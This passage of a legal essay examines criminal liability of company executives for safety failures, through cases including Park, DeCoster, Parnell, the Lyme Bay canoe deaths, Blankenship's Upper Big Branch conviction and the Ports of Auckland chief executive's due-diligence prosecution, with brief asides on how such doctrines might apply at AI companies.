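Prosecutors charged Acme and Park with five misdemeanours over the Baltimore warehouse. Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". After the January letter, he had spoken to the company's vice-president for legal affairs, who told him the head of the Baltimore division was already investigating and would correct the problem. Park did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. Under cross-examination, he conceded that sanitation was among his responsibilities, that largely the same people had handled it in both cities, and that the system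 "wasn't working perfectly".

Park's lawyer asked the jurors what a man with hundreds of shops could do except hire people he trusted and delegate to them. The prosecutor replied that the system had failed three times and that Park was the person who could change it.

The judge told the jury that Park could be guilty even if he "did not consciously do wrong" and had taken no personal part. The issue was whether, because of his position, he had "authority and responsibility" in the situation that led to the charges. His being chief executive did not require a guilty verdict. Asked to define a responsible relationship, the judge said that *Dotterweich* left that to the jury, and that he disagreed with the decision but would follow it. The jury convicted Park on all five counts, and his fine was $50 for each, or $250 in total.

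An appeal court ordered a new trial because the jury might have convicted Park without finding any "wrongful action", such as gross negligence. In *United States v Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the conviction by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that officers must seek out and remedy violations and, above all, set up measures to ensure none occur. He accepted that this was "perhaps onerous", but thought the public could expect it of people who volunteer to run businesses that affect its health. A prosecutor can make a case by showing that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so.

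Park's knowledge still mattered at the trial. The appeal court thought that the jury should not have heard about the 1970 letter, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Park claimed that he had been entitled to rely on his subordinates, and the letter showed that he had reason to doubt them, or, as a British court would have said, it put him on inquiry. The prosecutor needed the letter only to answer this defence.

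Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting with two colleagues, read the majority's opinion as requiring negligence and agreed with that standard, but he objected that nobody had explained it to the jury. In his view, the judge had in effect told the jurors to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty. Stewart also warned that a conviction obtained this way might lead to a small fine in one case and a prison sentence in the next. The majority replied that, taking the trial as a whole, the jurors must have understood that the issue was Park's accountability for the warehouse and not his job title. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Stewart's objection, because the jurors could have understood this without knowing how careful Park had to be.

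### The officer who was powerless

Burger allowed officers one defence. The Act does not demand what is "objectively impossible", so an officer can argue that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. He needs only to produce some evidence of this, and the prosecutor must still prove that he had the power. Park had not asked the judge to put this defence to the jury. Burger doubted that it would have fitted his case, because even if no chief executive could control daily conditions in 874 shops, that did not mean Park couldn't keep rats out of 16 warehouses.

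The defence is narrow because an executive who took reasonable care may still have had the power to prevent the violation. Suppose a chief executive pays for regular inspections, follows her experts' advice and replaces a bad warehouse manager, but mice get in through a gap that a more expensive door would have closed. She was careful, but she was not powerless, because she could have bought the door. If courts apply Burger's words literally, she is guilty. A warehouse manager who had asked head office for the better door and been refused would have good evidence of powerlessness, but the executive who refused him would have none.

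### DeCoster: prison for not knowing enough

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 salmonella made an estimated 56,000 Americans ill, and officials traced the outbreak to the company's farms. FDA inspectors found rodents among the hens, holes in the walls, and a building where manure reached the rafters. The company's eggs tested positive for salmonella at about 39 times the national rate.

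The federal appeals court's decision, *United States v. DeCoster* (8th Cir. 2016), sets out what the two men knew. Some tests of the barns and hens had been positive for salmonella since 2006, and positive results became more frequent. The family had eliminated salmonella from its farms in Maine by following consultants' advice. It hired the same consultants for Iowa in 2009 but did not carry out their recommendations effectively. The company tested its eggs once, in April 2009, after a restaurant that bought them had an outbreak, and the result was negative. It did not test them again until July 2010, when a new federal rule came into force.

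The DeCosters did not know the eggs they sold were contaminated. The government formally agreed that it had found nobody at the company who knew during the months covered by the charges.

Quality Egg's employees had also falsified safety records, lied to auditors and bribed a government inspector. The company pleaded guilty to two felonies, including bribery, and a misdemeanour. Father and son each pleaded guilty to a single misdemeanour as responsible corporate officers. The trial judge sentenced each to a $100,000 fine and three months in prison. He concluded that this was not a case of "a mere unaware corporate executive", finding that they had ignored the positive tests, that their hygiene procedures were "egregious", and that they knew employees had deceived and bribed inspectors.

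### Can the government jail someone without proving fault?

The DeCosters appealed under the constitutional guarantee of due process, which forbids the government to take away a person's liberty unfairly. They argued that they were going to prison for other people's acts. Several courts had already held that governments may not imprison people for vicarious liability, or liability for someone else's acts. In 1999 another federal appeal court had required personal blameworthiness beyond a "responsible relation" to the offence, the phrase judges use to describe officers under the food and drug law.

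The Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences by two votes to one. Judge Diana Murphy wrote that the doctrine punishes an officer for his own failure to prevent or correct a violation, so his liability is not vicarious. Jack had decided which barns to test, Peter had coordinated much of the work against salmonella and rodents, and neither claimed that he had been powerless to prevent the violations.

The DeCosters also argued that they could not go to prison for something they had not known about. Murphy answered that an offence protecting public welfare need not require a guilty mind if the legislature intended that, the penalty is "relatively small" and a conviction does not gravely damage the offender's reputation. Her court had previously held that even a year in prison was small enough. She cited a 1943 case in which a company president received three months for shipping adulterated eggs,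 and a 2011 case in which an executive received nine months. On this reasoning, Congress could not safely raise the maximum to, for example, ten years and leave the rest of the offence unchanged.

Judge Raymond Gruender cast the second vote, but he took the point about fault more seriously than Murphy had. He thought that imprisoning an officer merely for his position would raise grave constitutional doubts, and he avoided them by reading *Park* as requiring negligence, as Stewart had. The trial judge had found that the DeCosters "knew or should have known" about the dangers on their farms and how to reduce them, so they were going to prison for their own negligence.

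Judge Arlen Beam dissented, relying on *Staples v United States* (1994), in which the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who did not know that his rifle could fire automatically. Beam noted that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison, that the executive in the 2011 case had personally taken part in decisions to run unauthorised trials on patients, and that Quality Egg had recalled hundreds of millions of eggs once the FDA alerted it. He doubted that the government had proved even negligence.

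Beam seems wrong about negligence. The DeCosters had several years of positive results from their barns and knew from Maine how to deal with the problem, but they tested their eggs only once. Criminal law often punishes people who foresaw less. The majority's position still has a weakness that none of the judges had to resolve. If negligence justifies the prison sentence, a jury should presumably find it beyond reasonable doubt. Here a judge found it at sentencing, on the balance of probabilities, because the DeCosters had agreed to that procedure when they pleaded guilty. Gruender noted that they had not pursued the point on appeal.

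The full court declined to rehear the case, according to JD Supra's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied*, and the Supreme Court declined to take it. The decision therefore allows short prison sentences for officers whom a court has found negligent. It still leaves open whether a careful officer could go to prison only because he had the power to prevent a violation, though at least two of the three judges would probably have said no.

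### Parnell, who knew

Stewart Parnell owned and ran the Peanut Corporation of America, whose products caused another salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009. Investigators confirmed more than 700 cases, and health officials linked nine deaths to the outbreak. Parnell and his colleagues faked certificates stating that shipments were free of dangerous bacteria, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*. Nobody had tested some of the shipments, and tests of others had found contamination.

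The defendants' own emails took up much of the seven-week trial. Bloomberg Law's *The 11th Circuit Upholds Longest Sentences Ever Imposed In Food Safety Prosecution* quotes one in which Parnell wrote "just ship it" and complained that he could not afford to lose another customer. A jury convicted him of 67 of the 68 felonies charged, and in 2015 the judge sentenced him to 28 years. The ABA Journal's *Peanut executive avoids maximum 803-year sentence in food-safety case* reports the judge's statement that Parnell had acted for profit "notwithstanding the known risks". His brother Michael, a food broker, received 20 years. Food Safety News' *Six years of appeals ends* (2025) reports that both men were still in prison when they lost a further appeal that year.

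Prosecutors could not easily have obtained such a sentence under the food and drug law alone, since its felony carries at most three years. They also charged Parnell with mail and wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years a count. The judge took into account customers' losses of more than $100 million. Mary Wilkerson, who had worked at the plant as a receptionist, office manager and quality assurance manager, received five years for obstructing the investigation. Her sentence was 20 times as long as either DeCoster's.

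In August 2026, a lawyer for poisoned customers published *Eighteen Cases in Forty Years*, a list of American food prosecutions, on Marler Blog. Readers can use it to compare these executives with others.

| Executive | What he knew, or what prosecutors alleged | Harm | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Park | Knew of earlier rodents at another warehouse, and of those in Baltimore after the first inspection | Contaminated food; no illness alleged | $250 fine |
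| Eric and Ryan Jensen, melon growers | No evidence that they knew of the contamination | 33 deaths | Probation, including six months' home detention |
| Jack and Peter DeCoster | Knew that barns had tested positive, but not that the eggs were contaminated | An estimated 56,000 people ill | Three months in prison |
| Paul Kruse, ice cream company president | Allegedly concealed what the company knew; the jury could not agree | 3 deaths | $100,000 fine for a misdemeanour |
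| Stewart Parnell | Knew of positive tests and helped to fake certificates | 9 deaths | 28 years in prison |

The executives' sentences corresponded fairly closely to what prosecutors could prove about their state of mind, not to the number of deaths, although the decisive element was usually deception rather than knowledge alone. For example, ten of the twelve jurors in Kruse's trial wanted to acquit him of fraud, and prosecutors then settled for a plea to the misdemeanour, which did not require proof that he knew anything.

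Even proven deception doesn't guarantee prison. In March 2025, the former chief executive of Magellan Diagnostics pleaded guilty to a felony in a case about concealing a fault that made the company's blood tests understate lead levels. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) reports that he received a year of home detention and a $10,000 fine. The DeCosters went to prison even though their own convictions didn't involve deception.

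### How often prosecutors use the doctrine

Prosecutors seldom use the doctrine, although lawyers often write about it and Slabe cites it as a precedent for an AI offence. Marler Blog counts 18 food prosecutions of companies and individuals in four decades, and only twelve people who served time in federal prison. So far as public records show, nobody in the food industry has gone to prison as an unknowing responsible officer since the DeCosters. At least one executive's sentence was never announced, so the count may be incomplete. Executives still plead guilty to the misdemeanour. In 2024 the founder of a creamery whose cheese had killed two people received probation and a $100,000 fine.

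Federal policy has since turned against this kind of prosecution. In a May 2025 executive order, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, President Trump declared strict liability regulatory offences "disfavored" and told agencies to list the ones they enforce. Ropes & Gray expected the order to reduce criminal food and drug cases significantly if officials implemented it as written.

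It is debatable whether the order covers the misdemeanour. The order defines a criminal regulatory offence as a regulation that carries a criminal penalty, and Marler Blog points out that Congress put the food and drug misdemeanour in a statute. The distinction may make little difference in practice. The health department, which includes the FDA, undertook in May 2026 to consider alternatives to strict liability prosecutions, and investigators who are reluctant to refer cases may not treat an offence differently because it is in a statute.

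Under the Department of Justice's *Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026), prosecutors deciding whether to charge a regulatory offence now consider the harm or risk, what the defendant stood to gain, whether he had specialised knowledge or a licence, and any evidence that he knew his conduct was unlawful. Most of these factors would favour charging an experienced food executive whose products made thousands of people ill. An executive in Dotterweich's position, with no known awareness of the shipments and little harm proved, would have a good chance of avoiding charges.

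The people who brought these cases have also dispersed. In September 2025 the Justice Department dissolved its Consumer Protection Branch, whose lawyers had helped prosecute Parnell. It divided the work between a new health and safety unit in the Criminal Division and a new branch of the Civil Division. Many experienced lawyers and investigators left that year. In August 2026 the department gave formal authority to another new office, the National Fraud Enforcement Division (Day, Feagles and Vretsona, 2026, *What DOJ Fraud Division Rule Resolves, And What It Doesn't*).

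Prosecutors still use the misdemeanour against companies. In May 2026, a year after the executive order, Abuelito Cheese pleaded guilty to it over a listeria outbreak that killed one person and put thirteen in hospital. The FDA had found listeria in the company's factory and warned it about conditions there eight months before the outbreak. Under the plea agreement, the company would pay about $1.1 million. Marler Blog lists no charge against anyone who ran the company.

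## Two executives convicted after repeated warnings: Peter Kite and Don Blankenship

Written warnings make it much easier to prove what an executive knew. Peter Kite, managing director of a small British company that sold activity holidays, and Don Blankenship, head of the American coal company Massey Energy, both received written warnings about safety months before people died. An English jury convicted Kite of manslaughter. An American jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to break mine safety rules, a lesser crime that did not require proof that he had caused anyone's death.

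### The canoe trip in Lyme Bay

On 22 March 1993, eight teenagers from a Plymouth school, a teacher and two instructors set out in canoes from Lyme Regis, on the south coast of England. They were staying at the St Albans centre, which Kite's company owned. According to Tes' *Fatal catalogue of 'simple errors'*, most of them had never sat in a canoe until they practised briefly in a swimming pool the day before. They planned to paddle two miles to Charmouth and back in under two hours.

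The wind blew them out to sea and the waves swamped the canoes. The instructors had no flares or radio. The centre's handyman, who was meeting the party at Charmouth, reported them missing at 12.25. The centre's manager, Joseph Stoddart, did not call the coastguard until 3.07, and the coastguard then made mistakes too. Four of the pupils died.

Prosecutors charged Kite, Stoddart and the company, by then called OLL Ltd, with manslaughter by gross negligence. The House of Lords had restated the law on the offence a few months before the trial in *R v Adomako* (1994), a case about an anaesthetist who failed to notice that a patient's breathing tube had become disconnected. The CPS's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, the guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, still takes its definition of the offence from that case.

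The prosecutor must prove that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and negligently broke it, and that the breach caused or significantly contributed to the death. The risk of death must have been serious, obvious and reasonably foreseeable at the time. Henderson Chambers' *R v Hawkins Dixon MPM North West Ltd* (2021) explains that "serious" means much more than minimal or remote, and that a risk of injury is not enough. The jury must also consider the conduct bad enough to be criminal.

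A defendant can be found grossly negligent without having foreseen the death. A legal paper published by the Gosport Independent Panel, which investigated deaths at an English hospital, lists several states of mind that can justify the finding. They include indifference to an obvious risk of death, foreseeing the risk and deciding to run it, and failing to think about a serious risk that the defendant had a duty to address. An executive who did nothing after a clear warning probably fits at least one of these descriptions.

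### The instructors' letter

Nine or ten months before the trip, Joy Cawthorne and Richard Retallick, two instructors at the centre, wrote to Kite about its staffing, equipment and training. They told him to look carefully at safety, or he would find himself "trying to explain why someone's son or daughter is not coming home". Mackinnon (1993), in *Public inquiry into school trip deaths rejected*, quotes their account of a session in which one of its two instructors had never sat in a canoe. By their count, this left one real instructor for 23 beginners, when the British Canoe Union's limit was eight. They also complained that the centre provided no flares, tow-ropes or first-aid kits. They resigned after five weeks.

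Kite was based in London, according to the sea-kayaking handbook Kayarchy, but the letter made it very difficult for him to argue that he did not know how the centre was running its trips. The judge, Mr Justice Ognall, called the letter a "chillingly clear warning".

The instructors had also warned Kite in their letter about the danger that materialised, predicting a death and complaining about missing flares. The party had no flares on the day of the trip. The letter was harder to dismiss as exaggeration than the insurers' warnings in the Lion Steel case. It would also have helped prosecutors under *R v Rose*, the later optometrist case, because Kite's own staff had told him of the risk.

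Kite told the jury that he felt no personal responsibility for what had happened. In sentencing remarks quoted in *Negligence that ended in deaths* (Dore, 1994), Ognall replied that Kite could have used rules, properly qualified staff or close personal monitoring, but that he must have known what was required of him. In other words, Kite could delegate the work if he made sure that somebody competent did it.

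The Independent's *Boss is jailed over canoe deaths* reports that the jury convicted Kite and the company by majorities of ten to one. The jurors could not agree about Stoddart, and the judge directed his acquittal after prosecutors decided against a retrial. His acquittal is surprising because he ran the centre from day to day and Retallick had warned him too. Stoddart had replied, "It isn't going to happen here." His defence was that he had meant the group to stay close to the shore and had believed in the instructors' abilities, which was a bad decision but not gross negligence. His barrister added that Kite had overworked him and failed to support him. Jurors do not give reasons, so we don't know how much of this they accepted.

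### Kite's sentence, and what he might receive now

Ognall sentenced Kite to three years in prison and fined the company £60,000. He said there was force in the suggestion that Kite had been "more interested in sales than in safety". The Court of Appeal upheld Kite's conviction but cut his sentence to two years. According to The Herald's *Canoe tragedy manager has sentence cut*, Kite's barrister had told the judges that the longest sentence in a similar case was 21 months. Kite had already served 14 months, so he was eligible for immediate release.

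A defendant in Kite's position would probably receive a far longer sentence today. Nerys Lloyd was the sole director of a company that ran a paddleboarding tour on a Welsh river in 2021. She failed to warn her customers about a dangerous weir, and four people died. She pleaded guilty to gross negligence manslaughter, and in April 2025 a judge sentenced her to ten and a half years. Hello Rayo's *Former police officer loses bid to challenge sentence over paddleboarder deaths* reports that her appeal against the sentence failed in 2026. Unlike Kite, Lloyd was one of the instructors on the trip, but that can hardly explain a sentence five times as long as his.

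The law may soon distinguish more clearly between careless people and those who knew of the danger. In 2026 the Law Commission proposed a separate category of reckless manslaughter, for people who knew their conduct might cause death or serious injury and unreasonably took that risk. Gross negligence manslaughter would remain for conduct that was "truly exceptionally bad". The instructors' letter would be strong evidence of recklessness, and the prosecutor would not have to show that Kite had foreseen a death, because knowing of a risk of serious injury would be enough.

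### Why the size of the company mattered

OLL was the first company in English history to be convicted of manslaughter. The Law Commission's *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996) counts only three earlier prosecutions of companies for the crime, all unsuccessful, and describes OLL as a "one-man company".

At that time a company could be guilty of manslaughter only if someone who embodied it, its "directing mind", was personally guilty. In 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry, sank off Zeebrugge, and an inquest jury found that 187 people had been unlawfully killed. An official inquiry severely criticised the operator, P&O European Ferries. Prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals, but the judge directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior individuals, because there was not enough evidence to convict anyone who could be identified with the company.

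At OLL, the directing mind was obviously Kite. His guilt made the company guilty, which is the reverse of a prosecution under section 37.

Parliament replaced the directing mind test for corporate manslaughter in 2007, but it is still easier to convict the person in charge of a small company. The instructors wrote directly to Kite, who had the authority to fix what they complained about. In a large company, a similar letter would probably go to a safety department, and the chief executive might see one line about it in a quarterly summary. He could then say he had reasonably left the matter to specialists.

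Even in small companies, manslaughter charges against individuals often fail. Prosecutors brought them in about half of the cases on Northumbria University's list of corporate manslaughter convictions, and most did not lead to a conviction. In another case, four miners drowned when a Welsh mine flooded in 2011. Prosecutors said the manager had ordered blasting without properly checking for water in the old workings behind the coal face. He said he had inspected them, including the day before, and the jury acquitted him and the company.

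### Upper Big Branch and the charge of conspiracy

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners, making it the deadliest American coal mining disaster in decades. Blankenship, then Massey's chairman and chief executive, had retired by the time a federal grand jury indicted him in November 2014.

Under American mining law, an "operator" who wilfully violates a mandatory safety standard commits a crime. The term covers anyone who controls or supervises a mine, so it can include a chief executive. A first offence is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to Wall, Wood and colleagues in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2017).

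Prosecutors charged Blankenship with conspiring to commit this crime. A conspiracy is an agreement to break the law, even if nobody puts it into words. The prosecutors alleged that Massey's managers had an understanding that the company would keep breaking safety rules and pay the fines, because obeying the rules cost more. The charge suited a chief executive because chief executives don't personally hang ventilation curtains or clear coal dust.

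It also allowed prosecutors to treat toleration as a crime. The trial judge told the jury that a supervisor acts wilfully if he knows his mine is not doing something a safety standard requires and deliberately lets this continue. This is close to connivance in British law. But because the charge was conspiracy, the jury also had to find that Blankenship had joined the understanding and meant to further it. A chief executive who only discovered that his managers were breaking the rules would not be guilty of conspiring with them.

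### What Blankenship knew and controlled

Blankenship received daily reports of the safety citations government inspectors issued at the mine. Inspectors found 549 violations in 2009, many involving poor ventilation or build-ups of combustible material. In the 15 months before the explosion, only two mines in the country received more citations for serious violations.

The judge admitted the citations only as evidence of what Blankenship knew and intended, and told the jury at least twice not to treat them as proof that Massey had broken the law. Prosecutors proved the violations mainly through miners' testimony about unsafe working conditions. This was fair because an inspector can be wrong, but an executive who reads hundreds of citations still has reason to check whether they are right.

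Bill Ross, a senior safety official at Massey, had also warned him. In June 2009 a company lawyer wrote a memorandum for Blankenship setting out Ross's concerns. Ross believed the attitude at many Massey mines was "if you can get the footage, we can pay the fines", meaning that producing coal mattered more than obeying the rules. Blankenship recorded some of his own conversations, and the jury heard one in which he said that, after a fatal accident, the memorandum would be "a terrible [document] to be in discovery", the stage of a court case when each side hands over evidence. The remark is strong evidence that he understood the warning, though it does not prove that he agreed with it.

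Other evidence concerned Blankenship's control over the mine. He told its supervisor to reopen a section that lacked a legally required airway, and when a supervisor objected, Blankenship accused him of letting the safety agency run his mines. In another message, he gave an order to produce coal and wrote, "We'll worry about ventilation or other issues at an appropriate time." Employees told him that understaffing was a major cause of the violations. Less than two months before the explosion, Massey cut staff at the mine. Judge Wynn, in *US v. Donald Blankenship* (2017), reasoned that Blankenship would have had to approve the cut because he closely supervised staffing.

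The most direct evidence of an understanding came from Chris Blanchard, the executive in charge of the mine, who testified under a cooperation agreement. He said Blankenship considered it "cheaper to break the safety laws and pay the fines". But during nearly five days of cross-examination, Blanchard also said that he had not conspired with Blankenship and that the government had threatened to prosecute him. The case would have been much weaker without Blankenship's own messages and recordings.

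### The verdict

In December 2015, after deliberating for about two weeks, the jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate mine safety standards. It acquitted him of conspiring to defraud the United States by obstructing the safety agency, making false statements to the financial markets regulator about Massey's safety record, and securities fraud. The judge imposed the maximum sentence of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine, plus a year of supervised release. He left prison in May 2017.

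The acquittals removed the charges with the heaviest penalties, since securities fraud alone carried up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors had more success with deception charges against other people at Massey. The mine's security chief was found guilty of making false statements and trying to destroy documents, and a superintendent and a division president pleaded guilty to conspiring to thwart inspectors.

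### When recklessness counts as wilfulness

Blankenship appealed, mainly over the meaning of "willfully". The trial judge had told the jury that the word included acting with "reckless disregard" for whether a safety violation would result. Blankenship argued that a wilful crime requires the defendant to know that his conduct is unlawful.

The appeal court disagreed. Judge James Wynn wrote that the Supreme Court has given "willfully" different meanings in different statutes, some of which include recklessness. His own court had applied the word to a gun dealer who made errors in official forms. It held that a few accidental mistakes were not wilful, but that a court could infer the dealer did not care about the law if he kept making mistakes after officials had repeatedly warned him and explained why the mistakes mattered. Wynn thought the same reasoning applied to Blankenship.

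The history of the mining statute supported reading "willfully" to include recklessness. When Congress passed the statute in 1977, another appeal court had already read the word that way in the previous mining law, and Congress used it again. A Senate committee had also complained that mine operators found it cheaper to pay penalties than to make their mines safe, so Congress is unlikely to have wanted to make such operators harder to convict.

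The ruling's weak point is the trial judge's definition of reckless disregard, which included closing one's eyes to a safety standard, or being deliberately indifferent to it, when one "should have known" of the standard. "Should have known" sounds more like negligence. Wall and colleagues, who represented the government when Blankenship sought Supreme Court review, conceded that the instruction did not explicitly require him to have known the standards. But they argued that he had not challenged this part of the definition, and that a man who received daily reports of violations could not plausibly claim ignorance of the rules.

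The government also argued that recklessness made no difference to the verdict, because the judge had separately told the jury that Blankenship must have "intended that willful violations of mine safety standards be committed". The *Blankenship Appeal Brief* argued that the instructions on wilfulness had allowed the jury to convict without finding that intention. The government's reading is more natural, though the judge could have avoided the argument by leaving recklessness out. The ruling on recklessness may therefore matter more to a future executive charged with violating a standard directly than it did to Blankenship. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in October 2017.

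### Were the violations unavoidable?

Blankenship admitted pushing his managers to produce more coal and keep costs down. But he said he took safety seriously and had led a successful campaign in 2009 to reduce citations at all of Massey's mines. Coal industry associations supported his appeal, arguing that mining inevitably produces violations and that executives must make difficult decisions about production and safety.

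Some of this is true. A large mine has to follow so many rules that even a careful operator will sometimes break one, and the number 549 alone doesn't show how many violations Massey could have prevented. A conscientious chief executive might also ask for a daily report of violations. An accountant who helped design Blankenship's report told investigators that Blankenship wanted to know who the repeat offenders were.

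But the argument cannot explain the decisions that mattered most at the trial. Massey could have kept the section closed until it had a proper airway, and could have kept its staff after employees warned that there were too few workers. Blanchard testified that the company expected citations for violations it could have prevented, because preventing them all cost more than paying the fines. Blankenship's campaign may have been sincere, but his instructions to the mine suggest he was willing to make exceptions when safety slowed production.

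Wynn compared him to someone who drives a car knowing that its brakes do not work. Not wanting to hurt anyone does not excuse the driver. Likewise, an operator who ignores repeated warnings can be guilty even if he would have preferred the violations to stop.

The associations also warned that the ruling would discourage executives from supervising safety closely, because knowing less would make them safer from prosecution. Wynn answered that reckless disregard includes closing one's eyes, so an executive could not protect himself by staying away. That is a good answer for an executive who suspects a problem and avoids hearing about it, but it is less convincing for one who has never had reason to suspect a problem.

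### The evidence prosecutors did not disclose

After the trial it emerged that prosecutors had failed to give the defence 61 records of witness interviews, although they had disclosed about 370 others. *Report of Investigation into the Conduct of Former United States Attorney* (Ashton, 2018) found that two prosecutors had committed professional misconduct by recklessly breaking the Justice Department's disclosure rules, but had not deliberately hidden evidence. The government also handed over internal emails in which mine safety agency staff expressed dislike of Blankenship, sometimes in violent terms.

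Some of the interviews would have helped him. Massey's head of sales had said that Blankenship "pushed safety more than any other CEO in the industry". The lawyer who wrote the 2009 memorandum thought he was looking to Ross for solutions. She also said he seemed to regard Ross as "legitimate", which would have been less helpful because it suggested he took the warnings seriously.

A magistrate judge recommended overturning the conviction, but the trial judge refused in 2020, and the appeal court agreed with her. Judge Niemeyer, in *United States of America v. Donald L. Blankenship* (2021), wrote that the case was "not flattering to the government" but that disclosure would probably not have changed the verdict. Blankenship had worked closely with the five interviewed employees who had not testified, and he had listed four of them as possible witnesses. Most of what they could have said in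 his favour had come out when his lawyers questioned Ross and Blanchard. The agency staff who wrote the hostile emails had not testified and had no apparent part in the decision to charge him. SCOTUSblog's *Blankenship v. United States* (2022) records that the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in October 2022.

The courts were probably right about the verdict, because praise from colleagues would not have explained away Blankenship's own messages. It was less fair to say that he already knew where to find the evidence, because a defendant may know that a colleague could help him without knowing what the colleague has told federal agents. Blankenship's lawyers called no witnesses, and might have called some if they had read the interviews.

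### Deaths and toleration

Kite could not have been convicted of manslaughter if the canoeists had all returned safely, even though he would have ignored the same letter and the centre would have been just as dangerous. Blankenship's jury did not have to decide what had caused the explosion. He would still be guilty of conspiring to violate the safety rules even if, as he claims, the cause was a sudden inflow of natural gas.

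In principle, then, prosecutors could have charged Blankenship in 2009, before the explosion killed the 29 miners, but the criminal investigation began only afterwards. An offence of tolerating safety failures can prevent deaths only if somebody enforces it before a disaster, or if executives believe that somebody will.

A prosecutor also needs a different kind of warning to prove each offence. A list of broken rules helped to convict Blankenship, but manslaughter requires an obvious risk of death, which Kite's instructors had described to him in plain words. The same distinction would apply at an AI company, since an engineer who reports that a model has failed an internal test has not necessarily told the chief executive that it could kill someone.

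## The chief executive of Ports of Auckland: convicted of failing to check

Kite and Blankenship had been warned about the dangers they tolerated. Tony Gibson, who ran New Zealand's largest import port from 2011 to 2021, did not know that his night-shift workers were ignoring a rule about keeping away from cranes. A judge convicted him in 2024 because a reasonable chief executive would have arranged to find out. According to *Health and safety obligations highlighted in sentencing of former port chief executive* (2025), published by Maritime NZ, the regulator that prosecuted him, Gibson was the first officer of a large company in New Zealand to be convicted of breaching the due diligence duty.

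### Where the duty comes from

In 2010 an explosion at the Pike River coal mine killed 29 men. Under New Zealand law at the time, an officer was guilty of his company's safety offence only if he had directed, authorised, agreed to, acquiesced in or taken part in the failure, a test close to Britain's "consent or connivance". A Royal Commission thought this did too little to make company leaders ensure that they had working safety systems. A government taskforce recommended adopting the due diligence duty from Australia's model law, and Parliament did so in the Health and Safety at Work Act 2015.

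Section 44 of the Act holds an officer to the care, diligence and skill of a reasonable officer in the same circumstances, taking into account the nature of the business and his own responsibilities. Due diligence includes taking reasonable steps to:

- keep up to date with health and safety matters;
- understand the company's operations and their general hazards;
- ensure that the company has, and uses, suitable resources and processes to control the risks;
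- ensure that it has processes for receiving information about incidents and hazards, and for responding in good time;
- ensure that it has, and follows, processes for meeting its legal duties;
- verify that the company is providing and using all these resources and processes.

Section 27 of the Australian model law contains a very similar list. Under either law, an officer who approves a good safety rule must still check that people follow it, even if nothing has given him reason to suspect a problem. British courts ordinarily require such a reason before they find neglect.

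Under section 50 of the New Zealand Act, a court can convict an officer even if the company has not been convicted, because the duty is the officer's own. The prosecutor must prove that the company had a safety duty and that the officer did not exercise due diligence to make sure it complied. For the more serious charge, which Gibson faced, the prosecutor must also prove that the officer's failure exposed someone to a risk of death or serious injury. A company can also break the law even if its officer did everything he reasonably could.

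Judges call this a strict liability offence, although the prosecutor still has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer fell below a reasonable standard. The maximum penalty is a fine of NZ$300,000. Only a separate offence of recklessness can lead to prison.

### The death of Pala'amo Kalati

Pala'amo Kalati, aged 31, was a lasher, a worker who fastens containers to a ship's deck with metal bars. In the early hours of 30 August 2020, he and a colleague learned that the day shift had unfastened some containers by mistake. Their foreman told them to secure the containers again, although a crane was unloading the neighbouring bays.

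The port had a rule that nobody should come within three container widths, about 7.3 metres, of a working crane. Kalati was inside that distance, and the crane operator could not see him. When the operator lifted two containers, one of them was still locked at a corner to the container below. The lock gave way under the weight, and the lower container fell sideways and crushed Kalati.

The port company pleaded guilty to safety offences. Maritime New Zealand also charged Gibson with failing in his due diligence duty between May 2019 and August 2020. It alleged that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the port had clear and effective exclusion zones around cranes, or that lashers and crane operators coordinated their work. It also alleged that he had not verified either. Gibson's trial lasted seven weeks and had no jury.

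### The written rule and the night shift

The evidence showed that the rule was poorly understood. Bonnar (2024) recorded in *Maritime New Zealand v Anthony Michael Gibson* that the lashers' training manual did not mention it. One lasher thought the distance was "something like 5 or 3" containers, and another said that a three-container rule was unfamiliar. Even managers disagreed about whether the rule allowed people to work in the same bay as a crane.

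On the night shift, lashers often worked alone, although the port required them to work in pairs. Some stood beside a container as it came down so they could fasten it immediately, a practice they called "load and lash". They wanted to reach their break sooner, and new workers did not want to be the slow ones. Some supervisors knew, and one shift manager testified that he had seen lashers cutting corners and had told them to stop.

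This knowledge did not reach Gibson, partly because few people were observing the stevedores at night. The coaches who trained and observed them largely chose their own hours. Mick Lander, the stevedoring manager, estimated that at least 90% of the coaches worked by day, although half of the port's work took place at night.

Lander tried to change this. In 2019 he proposed dividing the stevedores into crews, each with its own coach, but his superiors allowed only a small trial. Gibson knew about the trial and supported it. Lander proposed the full scheme again in mid-2020, but it stalled. He then made the coaches observe night shifts for a month, but their contracts prevented him from continuing.

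The port introduced the crews only after Kalati's death. In a written statement to investigators in 2021, Gibson said the crews had been operating when Kalati died, though in the interview itself he said that Covid had stopped them.

### What Gibson was told

Gibson received a lot of information about safety, but little of it described what lashers actually did. In June 2020 he reported to the board that staff had observed lashers 13 times by day and eight times by night during May. The report did not give the proportion of workers who had followed the rules, which a chief executive would need to know.

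Other documents gave him reasons for doubt. A March 2019 report on handling loads included a table of incidents and near misses, but said the table probably did not reflect events at the port because people were not reporting them. In 2018 the auditors KPMG had recommended that the port assign safety responsibilities to particular executives and measure whether its main precautions were working. The executives planned a workshop on responsibilities for late 2018, but the monthly safety reports recorded repeated postponements. When they held it, they discussed safety culture more generally. Bonnar did not accept Gibson's evidence that the port had dealt with the recommendation properly.

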